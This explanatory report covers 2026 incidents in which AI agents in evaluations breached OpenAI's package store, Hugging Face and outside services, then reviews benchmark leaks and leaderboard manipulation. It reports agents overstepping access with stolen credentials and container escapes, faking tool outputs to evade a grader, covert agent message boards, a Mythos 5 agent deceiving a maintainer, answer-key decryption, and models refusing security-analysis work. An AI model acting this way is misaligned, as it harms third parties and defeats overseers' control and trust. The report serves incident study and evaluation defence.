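The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark with 898 tasks. Each task specifies a software vulnerability, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it powered about 95% of the agents involved.

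Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. Some tasks required extra software, so the agents could install packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many runs shared the same login to it.

### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble began in training on 12 May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have it and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also made Artifactory contact the internet for them, partly by using information from the board.

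An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down. OpenAI then closed the hole that had given the agents administrator rights, removed the shared login, started a fresh copy of Artifactory and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the public learned about this earlier breach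 only in August, when OpenAI described it at a security conference.

The fresh copy contained none of the old messages, but the research model had been in training while the board existed. On 8 July, its agents found a new way to leave notes, using folder names.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible, because the specified vulnerability could not reveal the flag.

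*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had worked out from the benchmark's published material how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks without solving the tasks.

The ExploitGym paper had led the agents to expect a second check, in which a model would read each transcript to see whether the agent had used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI had never installed this check, but the agents didn't know that and spent the next few days trying to defeat it. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the grader for the others.

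The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. By the afternoon, agents could run their own commands on the company's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator access to parts of its infrastructure. About 700 agents took part. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

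Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

### Harm, detection and repair

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, datasets or software supply chain, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The agents also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own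 customers' data.

The agents also downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They replaced a trusted CyberGym image in OpenAI's Artifactory cache with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the false image. If one had, the agent could have passed by breaking into a target it had supplied itself.

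Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its staff had asked Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that the models' safety rules made them refuse much of the work, so the company switched to an open model from Z.ai. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, and staff then began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

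OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying what its monitors needed to catch. An alert also may not have prevented the breach, since staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

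In response, OpenAI now requires the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the affected research environment, restricted access to the research model, and tightened its sandboxes and network controls. It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

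### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had treated Artifactory as a harmless way to install software. But an agent with only the permissions needed to install a package could also write to Artifactory, which could reach the internet. On 9 July, an agent that had broken out of its container tried to go online directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

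OpenAI also assumed that its runs were independent, but the tens of thousands of agents it launched to work alone shared one package store. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model found keys and code that agents from runs that had ended had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access.

Copying between agents is a measurement problem as well as a security problem. Evaluators usually treat repeated runs as independent observations of what a model can do. If one agent finds an answer and fifty others copy it from a shared folder, the results show fifty-one passes from one discovery, and the usual margin of error would be far too small.

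The last assumption was that the container would confine the agents. Agents broke out of containers into the surrounding virtual machines during the Hugging Face attack, and on 19 July they escaped another container through the Linux flaw mentioned earlier. OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand against what it then expected agents to do, but that expectation was out of date.

### Where OpenAI and the investigators differ

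When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, it said the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Its technical report in August still describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. It classified the main motive as understanding the grader for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%.

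The two accounts differ less than this suggests. In its August summary, OpenAI also says that most agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of the check they imagined. A transcript of a successful run would have served either purpose. But the difference in emphasis affects what a benchmark designer should learn from the incident. Better protection of the solutions at Hugging Face would not have removed the main motive of agents that already had their flags.

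The accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had faked the result of a command. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small experiments, and they found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries. Perhaps OpenAI means only that nobody altered the stored logs, which could still be wrong if the agent controlled what went into them.

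OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% are impossible to solve as intended. If both figures are right, models must have received credit for some of the impossible tasks, either by using a different vulnerability or by cheating. A grader that checks only the flag would not have detected this.

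OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The outside investigation can't confirm this, because its agreed scope excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The scope also excluded the activity in May and the break-in on 19 July. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, so unauthorised communication between agents apparently wasn't rare, though the full combination of events may have been.

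The investigation had other limits. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the findings, although the investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They received about 285 transcripts on their first two visits, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered the faked outputs on their third visit, when they had nearly all of it. There was far too much text for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The investigators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them about an attack that other copies of it had taken part in.

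### Two incidents at the AI Security Institute

AISI's larger incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks in which agents had to find protected data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents could therefore reach outsiders without escaping their sandbox, and none of them tried to escape.

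In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent engaging, without being specifically asked to, in sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person.

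The runs were not independent here either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used the accounts.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had been going on since 25 July, and the monitoring that caught it was not designed to watch the evaluation. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent.

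AISI is adding finer controls to its simulated networks, and its staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

The earlier incident was smaller and happened on the unsolvable task mentioned in the discussion of cheating rates. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. The institute has since strengthened its systems further.

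### What these cases can establish about cause and frequency

The attack on Hugging Face is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because Hugging Face detected and announced it before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators had wondered whether the disclosures were meant to advertise powerful models.

The causes are less certain. In all three incidents, some agents faced a task that was impossible or that they wrongly believed they could not solve within the rules. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. But agents also tend to work longer on tasks they cannot solve, which gives them more time to find a message board, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to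 join it. The effects of difficulty and time are therefore hard to separate. Impossibility, real or apparent, also cannot be the whole explanation, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

After the incident, OpenAI ran an experiment and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives to customers. The result is preliminary, but it is good evidence that the setup mattered.

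The role of training is harder to test. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the relevant training runs progressed, and that some received rewards for it. According to The Decoder, METR would like to establish cause by searching training data for similar incidents and, ideally, testing what happens without particular parts of the data. OpenAI had already locked away the research model, which was a sensible way to contain it but prevented the outside investigators from questioning it or repeating the events under different conditions.

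The reports are even less informative about how often agents attack. The 700 attackers were following one another, and of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The attack is better understood as one event involving 700 agents than as 700 separate decisions, so dividing 700 by the number of agents that OpenAI launched would give a misleading rate.

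AISI's breakdown implies that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These figures are hard to treat as general rates because later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, some prompts were faulty, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

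These incidents came to light through an intrusion at another company, unusual network traffic and a security alert, so an agent that left no such signs could have gone unnoticed. In late July, OpenAI said its review had found nothing else as severe, though it had found a few more accounts that agents had accessed during other evaluations. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, including runs that raised no alarm at the time.

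## How do test answers leak, and can they be kept secret?

Securing the grader does not stop a model from submitting an answer it obtained improperly, as OpenAI's agents could have done with the ExploitGym flags. A model can get such answers in three ways: from its training data, from the test environment, or from the internet during the test.

The three routes need different defences. Benchmark authors have to keep answers out of training data beforehand, because no sandbox can remove what a model has memorised. An answer left in the test environment is available to every agent, but the evaluator only has to delete it once. Whether an agent finds an answer online depends on what it searches for and what people have posted by then, so the evaluator has to control or check every run. Only the people who ran a test can certify that agents didn't obtain answers during it. *Benchmark Contamination*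 (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) concludes that a benchmark's authors cannot certify this in advance.

### Answers in the training data

If a benchmark is published in plain text, a web crawler may copy it into a training set. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends assuming that any test data a crawler can reach is compromised. It notes that OpenAI found BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, too compromised to use.

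It is often hard to prove that a model saw a particular test. Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data. Developers can search their own for matching text, but they may miss reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions. Sometimes a developer can only report a suspicion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and adds that contamination may have inflated it.

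A model can also gain an unfair advantage without having seen the questions. Angulo and colleagues divide leaks through training into four types:

- *Direct:* the training data contains the question itself, in any wording.
- *Derivative:* it contains the material from which the authors wrote the question. A private medical benchmark built from published case reports has this problem from the start.
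- *Temporal:* it reveals how something turned out, so a question that was meant to test prediction tests memory.
- *Distributional:* it contains so many similar questions that the model can follow a familiar pattern without the intended reasoning.

Keeping the test private prevents only the direct type. To check for the distributional type, Angulo and colleagues recommend changing names and numbers in the questions, or adding irrelevant clauses, and comparing scores on the original and altered versions. The evaluator should choose the changes before seeing any scores. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on familiar patterns.

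### Fixes left in the repository: IQuest-Coder-V1

In each SWE-bench task, an agent must fix a problem that the developers of a real software project have already fixed. The agent receives a copy of the project as it stood before the fix. If the copy includes the project's later history, the agent can read the fix there without going online.

This happened with IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models from IQuestLab. IQuestLab first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the first evaluation used outdated environment images that exposed later changes, and IQuestLab then repeated the test in the official environment. IQuestLab now reports 76.2% on the model's download page and in the technical report.

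On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the number of passes fell by 26, from 407 to 381. If that figure is right and a quarter of the 407 passes (about 100) were copied, the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the copied tasks without seeing the fix. Evaluators can therefore use the number of copied answers to judge how many passes to distrust, but it overstates how far the score will fall when copying is prevented. Some of the change may also be due to chance, or to other differences between the two environments.

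The corrected score could still be inflated if the training data included the fixes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* how they trained the models on the histories of software projects, using an earlier version of the code, the changes, and the later version. They also removed text that overlapped with common benchmarks. But SWE-bench takes its tasks from the same kind of public history, and a clean test environment cannot show whether these models, or any others trained on public code, remember a fix. OpenAI cited growing contamination as one reason it stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

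Removing the later history is simple. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it deletes everything recorded after the original problem report and cuts off the network. In its study of Opus 4.8, Cursor deleted the whole history before the agent started, restored it only for scoring, and blocked the network except for approved package registries. Hyrax (2026), a software company, reports that these restrictions lowered Opus 4.8's score by 14 points, but GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's by only one point each. Opus 4.8 evidently relied more on finding existing fixes than the other two models did.

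Blocking access to a project's history and the web makes the test less realistic, because programmers normally have both. Cursor therefore prefers tasks from private repositories, where an agent can use its normal tools without finding the answer.

### Answers found online: Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The task is to search the web, so an evaluator can't cut off the agent's network access. The agent is supposed to find the original information, but it may find a copy of the benchmark's answers instead.

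The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the model realised it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp, and decrypted the answer key. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, but Abdelnabi and colleagues report similar behaviour in agents that began to recognise BrowseComp after processing about 30 million tokens (small pieces of text) and then searched for its specification.

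In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the model's BrowseComp scores after improving its method for detecting cheating. It had already made a similar correction for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions across many subjects, which the model took with web access.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Original score | Corrected score | How Anthropic corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Marked three more answers wrong |
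| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Repeated 11 questions with the leaks blocked; eight answers were still correct |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | Found three more cases of cheating |

The corrections are tiny, but the method of correction matters. If Anthropic had marked all 11 leaked answers wrong in the multi-agent test, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%. Marking a leaked answer wrong assumes that the model could not have found it without the leak, whereas repeating the question tests that assumption. Repeating only the suspicious questions is imperfect too, because the model might answer differently on a second attempt even without a leak. For the single-agent test, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring configuration.

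In the 11 flagged cases, the model reached an answer in an unintended way. This count doesn't measure how often it decrypted anything.

Evaluators can block websites known to contain answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked such sites in both the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read every transcript for signs that the model had found the answers anyway, and people checked the cases it flagged. Blocking works only for pages the evaluator knows about. Anthropic had to extend its list for BrowseComp after finding leaks, and somebody can post another copy at any time.

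### Canary strings and encrypted files

A *canary string* is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's authors put in their files. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included those files. Developers who want to avoid contamination can also search their training data for the string and remove any document containing it.

Checking for a canary can miss a leak, though, or falsely suggest one. A model may have learned the answers without memorising the string, and someone who copies or rewords the questions may leave the string out. A model's failure to reproduce the canary is therefore weak evidence that it was not trained on the test. A model that does reproduce the canary may have learned it from a web page that discusses the benchmark but contains none of its answers.

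Abdelnabi and colleagues propose using canaries during the test as well. An evaluator could hide random values in places that an honest agent has no reason to read, and distrust the score of any agent that repeats one. This check would miss an agent that reads the answers without repeating a hidden value.

Encrypting test data makes accidental copying harder. Jacovi and colleagues suggest putting the data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password with it. This is meant to stop crawlers that collect ordinary text, while still letting researchers open the file. Simple compression is not enough, because some crawling systems unpack files automatically. Jacovi and colleagues also recommend a licence that forbids distributing altered copies, since a single unencrypted copy would defeat the protection.

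Jacovi and colleagues explicitly assume that everyone involved wants clean tests. An agent with a browser and a command line does not fit this assumption, because it can download the archive, read the password and open the file. The BrowseComp incident is a good reason not to rely on encryption during a test with web access. Encryption is still worth using, because it takes almost no effort and reduces accidental copying into training data.

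### Private tests and fresh questions

Keeping the answers off the internet gives stronger protection. With a hidden-answer leaderboard, researchers receive the questions, submit their answers and learn only the score. But a developer can have people answer the published questions, or somebody may reuse the questions elsewhere with answers attached. Maintaining a leaderboard is also expensive, and researchers may avoid it. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five leaderboards from the Allen Institute for AI and found that researchers had skipped each one for an average of 4.2 models, using the public development questions instead.

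A fully private test keeps both the questions and the answers hidden, but the evaluator must still show the questions to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question. Jacovi and colleagues argue that evaluators should refuse to send valuable test data unless the developer guarantees not to train on it. Outsiders usually can't check whether the developer keeps that guarantee, so evaluators have to trust the developer.

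Another approach is to replace the questions regularly. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, does this so it can test models on problems published after their training ended. The protection is temporary, since later models may have trained on those problems. New questions can also follow familiar patterns, and an agent with web access can find a solution posted the day before the test.

Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. A model might score higher this year because it improved or because the questions are easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for long-term comparison and adding a changing set of recent ones. This seems sensible, especially if evaluators report the two scores separately. If a model's score rises only on the stable tasks, contamination is one likely explanation.

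### Who holds the answers?

A private test is only as trustworthy as the people and companies with access to it. The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, shows why readers need to know who has access.

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI later reported that its o3 model had scored 25%, a striking result on problems that readers assumed no developer had seen. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project, but not what access OpenAI had. After criticism, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms:

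- OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark.
- It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
- It had also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

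Epoch AI admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying for the work.

Epoch AI also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic told Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. A commenter on *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that a company could benefit without training on the problems directly, for example by using them to check a second model that guides the training of the first. Using the test to choose between versions of a model would also tend to raise the final score, even if no version had trained on it.

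None of this shows that OpenAI did either of these things or that o3's score was wrong. But readers could not rule it out, and the company with the strongest interest in the score had access to the answers. Withholding 50 solutions was an improvement because Epoch AI could then test OpenAI's models against answers the company did not have. OpenAI would still receive the problem statements and could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the problems as well would have been safer, though OpenAI could still have seen them whenever Epoch AI tested a model on OpenAI's servers.

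A custodian can have a conflict of interest even if it takes no money from the company it tests. Cursor, for example, sells a coding tool, and its preferred private benchmark is its own CursorBench. The ARC Prize Foundation is a more independent custodian of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual patterns. The foundation itself tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on its private questions, while Anthropic trained the model on the public questions from the first version. The foundation still needs to protect its private questions from the company whose model it tests.

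An honest custodian can also lose the data, as happened with the private CyberGym files during the attack on Hugging Face. A benchmark's threat model should therefore include the company that stores the answers, the company that paid for them, and anyone who receives them to run or review the test.

### What secrecy costs

When a test is public, outsiders can find its mistakes. Anthropic did so while testing Opus 4.6 on GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark in which a model traces connections through a network. It found 24 wrong answers in the published data, unclear instructions, and a scoring rule that gave no credit when a model correctly answered that there were no matching items. The wrong answers were not in the longer version whose results Anthropic reported. Anthropic could not have corrected most of these problems with only a final score.

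Errors can be common even in a benchmark that experts recommend. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Hyrax reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after an automated review marked 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken. If the tasks had been private, only their custodian could have organised such a review.

Solutions also help people recognise cheating. NIST found that its automated review of transcripts became more reliable when the reviewer had the intended solution. NIST suggests that benchmark developers could share solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data and away from agents during tests. This is a reasonable compromise if developers give access to qualified critics as well as friendly partners.

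For some tests, the authors can publish the method for generating questions and keep the questions themselves secret. Outsiders can then check the method for mistakes, and an evaluator can generate a new set when the old one leaks. This works well for tests like GraphWalks, where a program can build a new network and calculate the answer. It is much harder for FrontierMath, where mathematicians have to write each problem and check its solution. For tests like that, the best option is probably to keep the current questions private, let independent reviewers inspect them, and publish them once they are retired.

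Readers can rarely tell which of these precautions an evaluator has taken. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5% fully described their protections against test questions appearing in training data, and none covered all five kinds of leak. Of the 21 documents where the system could have obtained answers during the test, one fully described how the evaluators had prevented or checked for this. These figures are rough because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed, particularly about whether a system could obtain answers during a test.

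## How can developers and outsiders distort leaderboards and model judges?

Some leaderboards, such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), have no answer key to leak because they rank models by public vote. On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the chance that A wins a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)). A model that leads another by 100 points therefore has about a 64% chance of winning a vote between them.

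Most leads on arena leaderboards are small. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top model had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place. This is a gap of about 56 rating points, or an average of about three per place, so a small distortion can change the order. The order matters commercially because, as Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, people now use these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

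### Publishing the best of several attempts

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena votes on 243 models. It found that Arena let some companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, while Google tested 10 and academic labs tested none.

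Submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the best score can raise the score even if all the versions are the same. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and each copy gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. The standard error of each copy's win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 1217.

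| Identical copies tested | Expected gain with 1,000 votes each | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, but the experiment is simple enough that this hardly affects its interpretation.

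Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from the noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary of their findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error in measuring them. Arena's own simulation of identical models found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table above. For 20 variants to produce a gain of 50 points, the spread in their scores would have to be more than twice the random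 error at 1,000 votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences.

Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair answer about any single company but a less convincing one about the ranking, because a company with many attempts can overtake one with a slightly better family of models and only one attempt. Arena says that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it made its policy on unreleased models public in March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that multiple variants were allowed, which suggests that the earlier policy did not make this clear.

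Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a model judge, so the result does not measure how much the model would gain with human voters. The experiment does show that a developer can train a model specifically for this style of test.

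Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of a model that was tested anonymously before release stays "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. In the example above, adding 2,000 fresh votes to the original 1,000 would reduce the expected gain from 17 points to about 6, and counting only the fresh votes would eliminate it. A company that releases a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't like, and Arena shares those results only with the company.

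### Entering extra models

A company can also enter copies of a model openly. Hays and colleagues proved that this can help the company even when every voter is honest and the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes perfectly, because each copy is another chance to get a high score by luck. They propose asking each company to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, so the company gains nothing from a lucky copy. This would not stop private selection, since their analysis assumes that the company releases every model it submits.

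Adding copies of an unrelated model can also raise a model's rank. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this on a dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes. For each target model, they added ten copies of the unrelated model that helped it most. One target rose from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places.

Entering extra models can raise a favoured model's place in the Arena ranking. One explanation is that Arena's method resembles the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate a point for each candidate ranked below them. Kiribati has used this rule, and political scientists have documented factions there nominating extra candidates to help a favourite. Nauru uses a variant that gives less weight to the lower places, and the tactic seems to work less well there. A similar change to the Arena ranking cut the largest possible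 gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly. Arena now lists only "first-party" models, which should make it harder to enter copies of somebody else's model.

### Rigging the vote

Outsiders can vote without submitting a model. In January 2025, two groups estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. Both used simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, and neither interfered with the live leaderboard.

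Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, first tested whether the models were anonymous. Arena discards votes where a reply names the model, but a simple classifier based on word counts could usually identify whether a reply came from the target model, with over 95% accuracy on the best prompts. The simulated attacker voted for the target whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise abstained.

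| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more conversations than votes because the target appears in fewer than 2% of conversations. Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost about $440 without any defences, almost all of it for building the classifier.

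Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also use conversations in which the target model does not appear. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote against a rival can improve the target's ranking. When the attacker knew which models were answering, voting in all 20,000 conversations raised a target by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when the attacker voted only in conversations that included the target. Hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a ranking.

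The defences made rigging harder but did not stop it. Suspending users who repeated the same choice too often removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical test could detect voters whose preferences differed from everyone else's, but attackers could evade it by copying the public ranking in some votes. When about a fifth of the votes in one of Min and colleagues' attacks were normal, the test caught only 20% of attackers, who lost less than 15% of their gain. Discarding votes for unlikely winners still left gains of six or seven places. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking to detect voters who copy it, although this also makes the leaderboard less accurate.

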